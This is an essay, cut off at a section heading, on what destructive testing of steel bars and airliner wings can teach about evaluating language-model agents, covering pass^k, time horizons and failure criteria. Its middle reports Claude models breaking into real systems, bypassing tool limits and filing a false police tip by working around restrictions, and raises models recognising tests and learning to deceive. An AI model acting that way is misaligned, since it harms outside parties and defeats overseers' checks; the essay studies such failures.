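# Destructive Testing to Failure for Language Model Agents

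## What destructive testing is and how it could apply to an agent

Destructive testing measures how much something can bear by raising the demand on it until it fails. Engineers pull metal bars apart, crash cars, shake model buildings on moving platforms and load aircraft parts until they break. These tests show the point at which an object fails and how it breaks, and the results are usually easier to interpret than those of an inspection that leaves the object whole. The method suits mass-produced goods, because breaking a few samples costs little, but not one-off structures such as dams. Programmers similarly try to make software fail to find the range within which it runs reliably.

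Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, now also work as agents, which pursue a task over many steps by calling tools such as a browser, a terminal or an email account. Before people rely on an agent, its developers need to know how far it is from failure. Several of the tests they already use look destructive. Testers set longer and longer tasks, break the agent's tools on purpose, or stage scenarios that put it under pressure. Whether the results support the kind of conclusion an engineer draws from breaking a wing in a test depends on details of the method, and the simplest engineering case shows most of these details.

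### A bar pulled apart

For a tensile test, a laboratory cuts a bar with two wide ends and a narrower stretch in the middle. The machine grips the wide ends, and the narrow middle ensures that the break happens where the instruments are. One end then moves slowly away from the other until the bar fractures, while the machine records the force and the length. To make the figures independent of the size of the bar, the laboratory converts them:

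stress = force ÷ cross-sectional area

strain = increase in length ÷ original length

A plot of stress against strain shows how the metal fails. At first, the metal would return to its original length if the machine released it. Beyond a certain stress, called the yield strength, some of the stretching is permanent. The highest stress the metal reaches is its ultimate tensile strength, and it breaks some time after that.

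As a hypothetical example, an engineer tests a steel bar with a cross-section of 100 square millimetres. The bar begins to stretch permanently at 30 kilonewtons and carries at most 50 kilonewtons before it breaks, which correspond to stresses of 300 and 500 megapascals. A rod of the same steel, with a cross-section of 200 square millimetres, will carry a walkway load of 40 kilonewtons, a stress of 200 megapascals. The steel is 2.5 times as strong as the job requires if failure means breaking, but only 1.5 times if it means permanent stretching.

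The bar is the specimen and the force is the load. The failure criterion defines whether failure means breaking or stretching permanently. The tester has to choose it beforehand, since the same bar pulled the same way fails at a different stress depending on the definition. The stress at which the bar meets the criterion is the failure threshold. The tester then divides this threshold by the stress the bar will bear in service to judge whether it is strong enough for the walkway. This ratio is the factor of safety. Engineers set a required minimum for it and report the surplus over that minimum as the margin of safety.

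Each bar breaks at a slightly different load, so laboratories break several and define the threshold as the load at which a bar has a stated probability of failing.

### Tests that stop short and tests that average

Suppose an inspector pulls the walkway rod itself to 50 kilonewtons, finds no damage and installs it. This is a proof test, which stops at a required load. Its advantage is that the rod survives, so the tested rod is the one put into use. But the inspector knows only that the rod's strength exceeds 50 kilonewtons; it might be 51 or 100. Statisticians call such an observation censored, because the test ended before the rod failed and so gives only a lower bound on its strength. Censoring can also be unplanned, as when the machine reaches its maximum force or the money runs out. With agents, it happens when the tester has no task hard enough to make the agent fail.

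Most published scores for language models come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks usually scored by the share a model gets right. Because the load doesn't rise, a benchmark can't find the threshold at which a model fails, and its average can hide inconsistent performance. *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this inconsistency with 544 questions that most people find easy, grouped into families of four close variants. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. On a single try, the five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly. When models had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and across the variants, the same five averaged 85.8%, and the lowest of them reached 80.5%. Across all 18 models, the gap between solving a family at least once and solving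 it consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

The measure behind the stricter score is pass^k, the probability that k separate runs of the same task all succeed. Kelly and colleagues build here on work by Yao and colleagues from 2024. Its more common relative, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds. If a model has the same chance p of succeeding on each run, and the runs are independent, then

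pass^k = p^k and pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If an agent succeeds on each run with probability p = 0.97, the chance that at least one of four runs succeeds (pass@4) is almost 1, while the chance that all four succeed (pass^4) is about 0.885. More runs raise pass@k and lower pass^k, so a developer who reports only pass@k is reporting the agent's best-case performance.

The average also doesn't show how a model's errors are spread across questions. Two hypothetical models could both score 97%, one with a 97% chance of answering each question correctly and the other always right on 97 out of 100 questions and always wrong on the other three. On pass^4, the first would score 88.5% and the second 97%. Users could learn which three questions to avoid giving the second model, but the first could fail on any question.

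Repetition can itself serve as a load. For the model with a 97% chance of answering each question correctly, the probability of an unbroken run of successes drops below one half at the 23rd attempt, which is a true failure threshold. Humanity's First Exam does not measure such a threshold. Its failure rates also don't show how often models get easy questions wrong in daily use, because Kelly and colleagues built families only from seed questions that at least one of five models had got wrong in four tries. This is a sensible way to find weak spots, and it showed that visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers and that extra reasoning helped far less there than on text. The tasks are also single questions, and Kelly and colleagues left agents out so that the results would reflect the model and not its tools.

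### What could load an agent

An agent is a model inside a loop. The model receives a task and a description of its tools, then writes a request to use one of them. A surrounding program carries out the request and returns the result, which the model reads before writing its next request. This repeats until the model declares the task finished or reaches a limit. A mistake at one step becomes part of what the model reads at the next. The specimen is therefore the model together with the surrounding program, tools, instructions and permissions, so even replacing the browser with a different one strictly creates a new specimen.

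Testers can increase several quantities in place of force. The most developed is task length, measured by the time a human would need, which is the basis of the "time horizon" that evaluators report. Testers can also raise the share of tool calls that return an error, or the number of runs that must all succeed. In a staged scenario, they can increase the pressure on the agent, for instance by giving it a goal that it cannot reach by permitted means.

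Failure is harder to define for an agent than for steel. An agent given an impossible task may stop and report that it is stuck, which is a good outcome for safety but a failure on a benchmark that counts finished tasks. If the agent breaks a rule and finishes, the same benchmark may score that as a success. The thresholds for incompetence and misconduct are different, and a developer can infer little about one from the other.

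### Five conditions for the transfer

Breaking the bar supports a claim about the walkway because the test meets five conditions. A test of an agent must meet the same five to support an equally strong claim.

1. The load has an order. Forty kilonewtons is more than thirty for any bar. Minutes of human work put tasks in an order of this kind, and so does the share of failing tool calls. Pressure in a scenario has no unit. Nobody can tell whether a threat of replacement weighs more than a conflict between two instructions except by watching what agents do, and a scale built that way presupposes the result.

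2. Failure grows with load. A bar that breaks at 50 kilonewtons would not have held 60, which is why one number can describe its strength. Language models give no such assurance. Kelly and colleagues contrast AI's part in formally verified work on famous mathematical problems with the same models' failures at tasks that people find routine. If the load is difficulty as humans feel it, a model may fail near the bottom of the scale and succeed near the top. The most a tester can hope for is that failure becomes more probable on average as the load rises.

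3. The specimens represent the product. Foundries often cut their test pieces from extra metal cast onto a large part, and the grain of that metal may differ from the grain of the part. A similar gap opens when testers strip an agent down. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company, which makes the Claude models, ran its cybersecurity evaluations without the safeguards that ship with the released versions, as is standard for such tests. A threshold from a test like that belongs to the bare model. Customers use something else.

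4. The tester knows the service load. An engineer can weigh a walkway. The counterpart for an agent is the deployment distribution, the mix of situations that it meets in real use and how often it meets each. Developers have records of past use, but users keep inventing new tasks, and a more capable model attracts tasks that nobody gave to the old one. Without some estimate of this mix, a finding that an agent fails on tasks of eight hours has nothing to stand next to.

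5. The mechanism of failure is the same in the test and in use. If the grips hold a bar off-centre, the machine bends it as well as pulling it, and a brittle bar then snaps at a misleading force. Time matters as well: metal that withstands a quick pull may slowly stretch under a smaller load that hangs on it for years. With agents the main worry is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is in a test, since a model that recognises a test may behave differently in one. The incidents that Anthropic assessed show how tangled this can become. In four cases testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, when a misconfiguration had in fact connected it to the open internet, and it gained unauthorised access to real systems. A model that takes a system for a stage prop might treat a real one with more care, or might not, and the bare fact of the intrusion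 does not settle which.

How many of these a tester needs depends on the purpose. A tester who only wants to find and repair faults doesn't need a known service load, or even an ordered load. Finding a threshold requires an ordered load and failure that grows with it. Turning that threshold into a margin requires all five.

### What the test destroys

A tensile test destroys its specimen, but a language model is a file of numbers, so a developer can copy it, run the copy until it fails and start again from the same state. This removes the economic limit on destructive testing and lets developers test to failure the same model that customers will use, rather than a sample that stands in for it. Copies also have no manufacturing variation. Results vary between runs because the model picks its words partly by chance and because situations differ, so a thousand runs describe one model closely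 but provide little information about its successor.

Any damage from a test is to the agent's surroundings. If the test is connected to the outside world, real people receive any messages the agent sends and any forms it fills in.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes cases of this sort. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, reached data that required a fee or an access token, and got around the limits of one of its own tools. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) recounts one case, in which a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July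 it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. Anthropic judged the real-world impact of the cases minimal and classed most of them as "persistence", in which Claude cannot complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that the company also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. The suspension will last until Anthropic's monitoring can detect such behaviour, according to Twin Cities News Talk's *Anthropic Halts Internet Access Amid AI Model Issues* (2026).

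When an overloaded agent fails by misbehaving, the failure looks like persistence. The agent could not complete the task by permitted means, and it broke a rule rather than give up. These tests did not have to be designed to push the agent to failure, since a randomly chosen web page was enough to cause it.

Unlike a bar breaking in a test, such damage is also easy to miss. The Philadelphia police learned of the false tip only when Anthropic told them, more than eleven weeks later. To check for further break-ins like the four it had assessed, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts of what its models had done and had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged. It found no other case of similar or worse severity.

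Isolation is the obvious remedy, but an agent cut off from the live internet has to work with copies of websites, simulated inboxes and invented colleagues. The more thoroughly a developer isolates the test, the less it resembles the environment where the agent will work, and the more clues the model has that it is being tested.

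## Aircraft wings loaded until they break

Before an airliner can carry passengers, its manufacturer must show regulators that the structure is strong enough. Part of the evidence comes from a static test, in which engineers fix a complete airframe in a rig and slowly bend its wings upward until they reach a required load or break. The test meets all five conditions that made the tensile test informative, though much of the work needed to meet them happens away from the rig.

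### How engineers set the load

*CS 25.301 Loads*, part of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) rules, defines limit load as the largest load expected in service. Ultimate load is limit load multiplied by a factor of safety, normally 1.5. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses the same definitions.

Engineers can't wait for the worst flight of an aircraft's life to learn its limit load, so the rules prescribe severe manoeuvres and gusts from which to calculate it. One is a sharp pull-up, which the rules describe by a load factor n, the lift on the aircraft divided by its weight. CustomsMobile, a site that reprints US regulations, gives the smallest n for which a manufacturer may design:

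n = 2.1 + 24,000 ÷ (W + 10,000)

Here W is the maximum take-off weight in pounds. The result can't go below 2.5 and need not exceed 3.8. The formula reaches 2.5 at 50,000 pounds, so the minimum of 2.5 g (2.5 times the force of gravity) applies to every large airliner.

Engineers then calculate how the lift spreads along the wing and check the method on an instrumented aircraft in flight. Under EASA's guidance, these flights generally need not go beyond about 80% of limit load, and engineers extrapolate to higher loads.

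A manufacturer can also reduce the load on a wing instead of strengthening it. In *Supersize Wings*, Airbus engineer Rob Bray describes how the A380 moves its control surfaces during manoeuvres and turbulence to relieve the wing, and pumps fuel between tanks for a similar purpose. Together these techniques saved more than two and a half tonnes of wing weight. The wing then depends on a control system, and EASA requires the manufacturer to account for the failure of such a system.

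### What the factor of 1.5 covers

Zipay, Modlin and Larsen, in *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft*, trace the 1.5 factor of safety to US Air Corps requirements of 1930, which at first applied it only to loads on the tail. Nobody derived the number from theory; aircraft with an implied factor of about 1.5 were already flying safely when the Air Corps made it a formal design requirement in 1934.

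The three engineers, all from NASA, wrote partly to correct colleagues who expected too much of the factor. The factor covers loads beyond limit load, the extra bending that such loads cause, and parts that are thinner than the analysis assumed but still within tolerance. It doesn't cover errors in the analysis, poor design, variation in the metal's strength, or manufacturing mistakes. Engineers have to control each of those separately.

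In rare cases, aircraft meet loads beyond the limit. In 1966 a BOAC Boeing 707 broke up when it met a gust far above its design limit. In 1985 a China Airlines 747SP fell 30,000 feet out of control and survived forces of up to 5 g.

The protection the safety factor provides depends on how often large loads occur. Zipay and colleagues illustrate this with loads that follow a normal distribution and airframes that break exactly at ultimate load. If limit load is three standard deviations above the mean, the probability that a load exceeds it is about 1 in 740. Ultimate load is then 4.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the probability of exceeding it is about 1 in 294,000. But large loads may not become rare so quickly. If the probability of exceeding a load were inversely proportional to the square of that load, limit load would be exceeded only 2.25 times as often as ultimate load.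 Engineers therefore need the distribution of loads as well as a wing's breaking point to calculate the probability that it will fail in service.

### Inside the rig

Early builders tested a wing by turning it upside down and piling sand on it, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Then & Now*. A Seattle Times report in The Columbian describes Boeing's 2019 test of the 777X at its factory in Everett, Washington. Weighted pulleys bent the wings more than 28 feet upward, compared with about 9 feet at most in normal flight, while other forces bent the front and back of the fuselage downward. Boeing also pressurised the cabin to about 10 pounds per square inch, which this test doesn't usually require. The loads matched a manoeuvre at 3.75 g, 1.5 times the prescribed 2.5 g, while normal flight reaches at most 1.3 g.

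Engineers raise the load in stages so they can compare measurements with predictions at each one. When Boeing broke a separate section of 787 wing in 2008, it raised the load in 10% steps to 130% of limit load, then increased it steadily until the structure failed, FlightGlobal reported.

Under the rules, the structure must not suffer harmful permanent deformation at limit load. At ultimate load it may deform permanently, but it must hold for at least three seconds. The hold distinguishes a wing that can carry the load from one that reaches it only momentarily before collapsing.

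After an airframe holds the load, engineers still have to analyse the test data. When the full 787 airframe reached ultimate load on 28 March 2010, Boeing (2010) described the initial results as positive but declined to call the test a success. Sensors had collected thousands of data points a second for more than two hours, and Boeing analysed them before announcing on 7 April that the airframe had met every requirement.

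### Four tests and their margins

The margin of safety expresses the surplus or shortfall in strength as a fraction of the requirement:

margin of safety = strength ÷ (1.5 × limit load) − 1

The original 777 wing had a strength of 1.54 times limit load, about 2.7% more than the 1.5 times the rule required (1.54 ÷ 1.5 − 1 ≈ 0.027).

| Aircraft | Year | Highest load, as a multiple of limit load | Outcome | Margin of safety |
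|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 777 | 1995 | 1.54 | Wings broke | +0.027 |
| Airbus A380 | 2006 | Between 1.45 and 1.5 | Both wings cracked | −0.033 at 1.45 |
| Boeing 787 | 2010 | 1.5 | Boeing stopped the test | At least 0 |
| Boeing 777X | 2019 | 1.48 | Fuselage ruptured | −0.013 |

Boeing's *Ultimate Load Test of 777 Wing, 1995* gives the 777 wings' breaking point, because Boeing deliberately kept loading them past the requirement. Boeing stopped the 787 test at the required 1.5 times limit load and eased the wings back down, because breaking composite wings could release harmful fibres into the air. The 787 result is therefore censored, showing only that the margin above the requirement is at least zero.

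The 777X result is harder to interpret because the wings didn't break. Compression buckled the aluminium skin on the underside of the fuselage, just behind the wing, and the pressurised cabin burst. The 1.48 figure is therefore a failure threshold for that part of the fuselage but only a lower bound for the wings. Kitplanes' *Stressing Structure* explains that each margin applies to one load condition, one location and one mode of failure. A single margin given for a whole aircraft is the smallest of these.

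All four results lie close to 1.5 because extra strength adds weight. Zipay and colleagues estimate, from aluminium aircraft built between 1930 and 1950, that a factor of 1.4 instead of 1.5 would cut structural weight by about 4%. A wing that held three times its limit load would be safe but too heavy for commercial use. A good design therefore has a margin just above zero, which takes accurate prediction to achieve. An aircraft with a small negative margin can still be strong. The 777X fuselage failed its test while carrying almost 1.5 times the largest load that Boeing expected in service.

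### Why one specimen is enough

An aircraft manufacturer usually tests one airframe, whereas a laboratory breaks several steel bars because no two are quite alike. One airframe is enough because the test is mainly meant to check a calculation. Mark Jenks, who led development of the 787, told Smithsonian magazine that certification is based on "analysis supported by test".

The analysis uses a finite element model, which divides the structure into small pieces and computes how each deforms and passes force to its neighbours. Manufacturers need this analysis because they must prove the structure's strength under every critical loading condition, and an ultimate load test often leaves the specimen permanently bent. The FAA's *Proof of Structure* (2014) describes proof by testing alone as impractical in most cases, but it accepts such models for complex structures only after full-scale tests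 have validated them. Engineers therefore test a few severe conditions, compare the measured strains with the predicted ones, and use the model to calculate margins for the untested conditions.

Comparing the predicted and actual breaking loads matters even when the wing passes. Suppose a model predicts that a wing will break at 1.60 times limit load, and it breaks at 1.52. The wing has met the requirement of 1.5, but the model overestimated its strength by about 5%. Suppose the same model also predicted a strength of 1.545 under a different, untested load, a margin of +0.03. If the error is the same there, the true strength is about 1.47 and the margin is −0.02, so the wing would not meet the requirement under that load. The FAA's guidance calls for an investigation whenever test and analysis disagree, whether or not the specimen broke early.

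Smaller tests account for variation between specimens. Engineers measure the strength of many samples of each material and use a statistically cautious value in the model. They also test joints, panels and larger sections. Boeing ran more than 100,000 smaller-scale tests for the 787. Testing the full airframe then shows whether parts that engineers already understand behave as predicted when assembled.

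A manufacturer without a reliable model can still use what the FAA calls the "test only" route, but the tests must cover all the critical design loads. If a metal structure has only a single path for carrying a flight load, the manufacturer must normally also multiply the test load by 1.15 to allow for variation in the material, which makes ultimate load 1.725 times limit load.

Earlier tests can reduce the testing a new aircraft needs. The FAA explained in the Federal Register (2014) that it normally requires tests to ultimate load where analysis alone has not proved reliable, but may accept lower loads if relevant earlier tests support the analysis. A slightly heavier version of a proven aircraft may need no new test, while a structure with a new design concept or material needs testing to ultimate load.

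### How Airbus avoided a second test

The A380's wings failed on 14 February 2006 in Toulouse. According to AIN's *Airbus thinks it has overcome A380 structural test failure* (2006), both cracked at the same moment, between the engines, with the tips more than 24 feet above their resting position. Alain Garcia, Airbus's head of engineering, told FlightGlobal that the company's model had already shown "no margin at ultimate load", because Airbus had worked to save weight. The wing broke within about 3% of the target, which Garcia took as proof that the model was accurate. He said Airbus had since refined the design of the production wings and would use the calibrated model to show that they were strong enough. He expected "essentially no modifications".

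The following month, FlightGlobal quoted Noël Forgeard, co-chief executive of Airbus's majority shareholder, as saying the test "will not be redone".

In *A380 Broken Wings* (2006), a forum thread started by vpcaptain, pilots and engineers argued about whether Airbus should test another wing. One poster wanted Airbus to break a new wing whatever the cost, because testing the earlier wing did not prove that the refined production wings were strong enough. Another asked why anyone bothers with the test if regulators will accept a computer model after the wing fails it. The best answer in the thread was that a full-scale test can reveal interactions between parts that engineers did not anticipate. If the failure is local and simple, engineers can calculate the repair. The larger and more complicated the repair, the stronger the case for another test.

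EASA's guidance likewise bases the need for more testing on how well the manufacturer understands the failure and how far the test validates the analysis. Airbus's model had predicted a strength close to the load at which the wing broke, which is good evidence that Airbus understood the failure. But the model overestimated the strength, and because the design had no margin, even a small error mattered. The factor of safety couldn't make up for the error because it doesn't cover errors in analysis.

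Airbus eventually strengthened the wing. Max Kingsley-Jones reported in Flight International that it had begun installing an interim package on aircraft in production while it worked on a permanent redesign. An Airbus engineer told him that EASA had reviewed the findings and "approved our approach", and that the evidence would go into the certification documents. A later Flight International report, reproduced in the forum thread *A380 modification because of the test results*, said the changes added 30 kilograms to wings already built, with 16 from reinforcing strips and 14 from the bolts. European and US regulators certified the aircraft in December 2006.

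The sceptics were right that the original wing needed changing, and Garcia's first forecast was too confident. The sceptics' case for breaking a second wing was weaker, because Airbus knew where the structure had failed and could check the model against measurements from the failure. One poster pointed out that lowering the aircraft's permitted weight would also have restored the margin, by reducing the wing's limit load.

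A slow test to ultimate load also does not check for other kinds of failure. Cracks later appeared in brackets inside A380 wings in service. The Conversation's *The Airbus A380 wing cracks* describes EASA's warning that the cracks could weaken the structure if not found and repaired, and Airbus's reply that the brackets were not part of the main load-bearing structure. Manufacturers use separate full-scale fatigue tests to look for damage from repeated loads.

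### The dispute over transfer to AI

Joshua Achiam, who later became OpenAI's head of mission alignment, argued on Twitter in 2021 that AI developers should adopt the safety practices of other engineering professions. He called rejecting those practices wholesale one of the dumbest mistakes smart people had ever made. In 2022 he imagined hundreds of pages of specification that would define the required behaviour and acceptable error for each area of use.

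In *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, a study of aviation for Microsoft, Alp describes how closely such testing depends on standards. Manufacturers test to develop a design, check that it works, show that it complies with regulations and confirm that each finished aircraft matches the design. The A380 wing's break at 1.45 times the limit load counted as a failure only because a rule already required 1.5.

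AI developers could likewise set their requirements before they test. Regulators can set a useful requirement from experience long before anyone has a complete theory, as they did with the 1.5 factor. But the Air Corps had a record of aircraft flying safely with about that factor, and no comparable record exists for a new agent.

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who used to work at an engineering firm, replies to Achiam in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can do what the most capable humans do. Byrnes writes that high-reliability engineers know exactly what a product should do in every situation that matters and exactly what conditions it will face. They understand how it works well enough to predict its performance from its components, and they use tests to check those predictions. Engineers would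 have none of this for an AI that founds and runs a company. It would be valuable because it did things nobody had thought of, so nobody could specify beforehand what it should do.

Byrnes argues that if a specification listed only what the AI must not do, a capable system would find loopholes in the letter of the list. If developers could make the system follow the spirit of the list, the single rule "don't do bad things" would be enough.

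The wing supports part of his argument. Its specification is very short. The wing must not deform harmfully at limit load or fail at ultimate load. Engineers don't have to describe every flight, because storms, turns and heavy cargo all act on the structure as forces, and a manageable set of severe cases covers them. An agent's tasks have no common measure like force, so a tester can't combine an angry email, a confusing website and an expired password into one quantity and multiply it by 1.5.

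One commenter on Byrnes's essay suggested aiming for high reliability on small, well-defined tasks. Byrnes replied that this is like engineering a car for a warm, dry indoor track when people will drive it fast in cold rain. His reply is a good one if the agent will face conditions it wasn't designed for, but the commenter has the better argument if the agent's owner can prevent that. A narrow agent that only sorts invoices, and has no permission to pay them, may have a short specification and a known range of inputs.

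*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) divides the engineering of critical systems into eight steps, from describing the environment, through requirements and hazard analysis, to verification and an overall argument for safety. Machine learning makes it hard to specify how a system works and to verify that it works that way, because developers don't understand how it operates in each case. General-purpose models also make the earlier steps harder, because their makers don't know where customers will use them. Those steps fall to whoever builds the application.

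They attribute no modern aircraft accident to a failure to verify software and systems against their safety requirements. The faults were in the requirements themselves. In the two fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, engineers had not dealt properly with the hazard of a single faulty sensor. Agent testers could make a similar mistake by carefully measuring an agent's failure threshold under the wrong load.

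Bloomfield and Rushby recommend guards rather than concluding that the methods are useless for AI. Guards are simpler, more trustworthy components that keep a system within safe limits without requiring a full understanding of its interior. For an agent, a guard could be an independent program that blocks any payment above a fixed sum. This is a little like lowering the A380's permitted weight, because the owner reduces the maximum load without changing the system itself.

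*A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, an essay by a former ExxonMobil reliability engineer for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that safety engineers usually have years of historical data and detailed causal models, while leading AI companies have benchmarks instead. The essay also distinguishes evident failures, which operators notice in normal use, from hidden ones, such as a flat spare tyre. Training a model to pass tests for deception may teach it to deceive more skilfully, which turns an evident failure into a hidden one.

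When Airbus bolted strips onto the weak part of the wing, the metal there became stronger in flight as well as in the rig. An agent, unlike a wing, can learn to recognise a test. If developers train it on the scenario it failed, a better score could mean that they have removed the fault, or only that the agent now recognises the scenario. They need new tests to tell which.

A test can still be useful when nobody understands the mechanism of failure. Early builders loaded wings with sand before they had good methods of calculating stress, and they still learned which wings broke. Today's rules still allow a "test only" route, but a manufacturer who takes it must test all the critical loads, and nobody can list those for an agent in open-ended use. The lack of a known mechanism matters most when a developer tries to apply a margin measured on tested tasks to untested ones.

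Developers could check how well they can predict an agent's failures by writing down a prediction before each test, as Airbus did for its wing. They would record the task length or the rate of tool errors at which they expect the agent to fail, and why. Airbus's prediction was off by about 3%. If developers' predictions were reasonably close on several unfamiliar kinds of task, they would have some grounds for extending a margin to a task they had not tried.

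## Fatigue tests and the length of task an agent can finish

A wing that holds its ultimate load once may still crack under much smaller loads if they are repeated often enough. Engineers call this fatigue, and they test for it by applying the same force repeatedly and counting the cycles until the specimen breaks. Agents have a problem that looks similar. An agent that rarely fails at tasks that take a person ten minutes may fail at most tasks that take a person ten hours. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has made task length the best-known measure of what an agent can do. Its curve of success against task length resembles a curve of survival against cycles, but the resemblance alone doesn't show that an agent's performance deteriorates during a long task.

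### How metal wears out

A fatigue crack usually starts where the shape of a part concentrates stress, such as the corner of a window or the edge of a rivet hole. Each load cycle extends the crack a little. A longer crack concentrates more stress at its tip, so each later cycle extends it more, until the remaining metal can't carry the load. The crack remains when the load is removed, so resting the part doesn't help.

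In the 1850s and 1860s the German engineer August Wöhler tested railway axles by bending them repeatedly at different stresses. Laboratories still plot such results as a stress-life curve, which gives the number of cycles to failure at each level of stress. Over much of its range the curve follows a power law:

N = C ÷ S^m

Here N is the number of cycles to failure, S is the size of the stress cycle, and C and m are constants for the material and shape. For welded steel joints m is about 3, so a 10% increase in stress shortens the life by about a quarter. Many steels have a stress below which specimens survive ten million cycles. The laboratory usually stops the machine at that point, so the test is censored.

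Parts in use undergo a mixture of stresses. Engineers often add up the damage with Miner's rule, which counts each cycle as using up 1/N of the part's life, where N is the number of cycles the part would last at that stress alone. Suppose a joint would last 100,000 cycles at a low stress and 20,000 at a high one. After 50,000 low cycles and 4,000 high ones, by this rule it has used 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7, or 70%, of its life.

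Fatigue lives vary much more than strengths do. Seemingly identical specimens can differ several-fold in the number of cycles they survive at the same stress. A single airframe that lasted exactly one design life would therefore be weak evidence about how long the rest of the fleet would last, so manufacturers run full-scale fatigue tests for two or more design lives. Airbus's A380 fatigue airframe went through 47,500 simulated flights, 2.5 times the 19,000 in its design life.

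The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, shows how such a test can mislead. In January 1954 a Comet broke up near Elba after 1,290 pressurised flights, and in April another crashed near Naples after about 900. Yet de Havilland had pressurised a section of Comet cabin about 18,000 times before it failed. After the crashes, government investigators put a complete Comet in a water tank and repeatedly pressurised its cabin, which burst after the equivalent of roughly 3,000 flights. The public inquiry under Lord Cohen attributed the Elba accident to fatigue of the cabin.

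The usual explanation for the test section's long life is that de Havilland had already used it for strength tests, at up to twice the working pressure. The overload stretched the metal at the most heavily stressed points. When the pressure came off, the surrounding metal squeezed those points, which offset part of the tension in every later cycle. No Comet in service had received this treatment. Miner's rule doesn't capture the effect because it ignores the order of the loads.

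A language model can score higher on a test if its training data includes the tasks or their solutions. METR limits this by keeping roughly 85% of its tasks private.

### Task length as the load

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, Bloom and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is how long a task takes a human expert when an agent succeeds at tasks of that length half the time. The horizon does not measure how long an agent can run on its own. Agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

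To measure how long each task takes a person, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt it and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For tasks without reliable times, it uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks. It then runs the agent six times on each task. Software scores the runs, and reviewers look for any in which the agent got the score without doing the work. The 228 tasks in the current suite are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and take people from about a second to more than 20 hours.

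To find the horizon, METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to success against the logarithm of task length. In terms of the length t itself, the probability of success is

P(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

where h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success declines. With a horizon of 8 hours and β = 1, the agent succeeds on 80% of 2-hour tasks and 33% of 16-hour tasks. The best model in the original study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, which implies a β very close to 1.

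Human completion time ranks tasks by difficulty, but multiplying it by the same factor doesn't always add the same difficulty for an agent. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Drew Nguyen and Fithian (2026) fitted more flexible curves to data from 26 models on 228 tasks. Difficulty for the models hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes of human time and rose steadily outside that range. An agent whose horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both horizons grew tenfold.

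The human times are uncertain. In the post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) included that uncertainty in the calculation, which widened the intervals around the horizons by 14%. METR also leaves out attempts in which people failed, and accounting for them raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The estimated rate of improvement was much more stable, with the doubling time changing by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Time horizons are therefore more dependable for comparing models than for deciding whether a particular agent can do an eight-hour job.

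### When the tasks stop breaking the agent

In late 2025 METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, was about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had forecast in January 2026 that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March she considered that forecast much too low, as she explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

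The interval is so wide because Opus 4.6 failed too rarely. The suite had 19 software engineering tasks that METR estimated at more than 8 hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. The newsletter Understanding AI pointed out that estimating a horizon requires tasks both shorter and longer than it. Without enough hard tasks, curves with much longer horizons can also fit the data. METR has no task longer than 30 hours, so the upper end of the interval, 66 hours, comes entirely from extrapolating the curve.

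When METR released the enlarged suite in January, it acknowledged that the suite still contained relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do (METR, 2026). Its February progress report described the suite as nearly saturated (METR, 2026). In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. In the title of METR's next update, in November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote that the capabilities that matter for AI research and development were growing quickly and becoming more difficult to measure.

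If specimens stop breaking, a fatigue laboratory can keep the machine running. To test agents for longer, however, METR has to write longer tasks and pay experts to spend days on them. Each task also has to stay coherent. A thousand one-hour problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a team could split them up. METR has in mind work such as debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes the next problem.

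The fit is less reliable when a model fails too few long tasks or unexpectedly fails short ones. The logistic curve has only two parameters, so a few mistakes on very easy tasks flatten the whole curve, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. In a March note on modelling choices, METR (2026) found that reasonable alternative curves cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. The choice of tasks has a larger effect on the 50% horizon, often changing it by a factor of two in either direction.

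### A constant chance of failing

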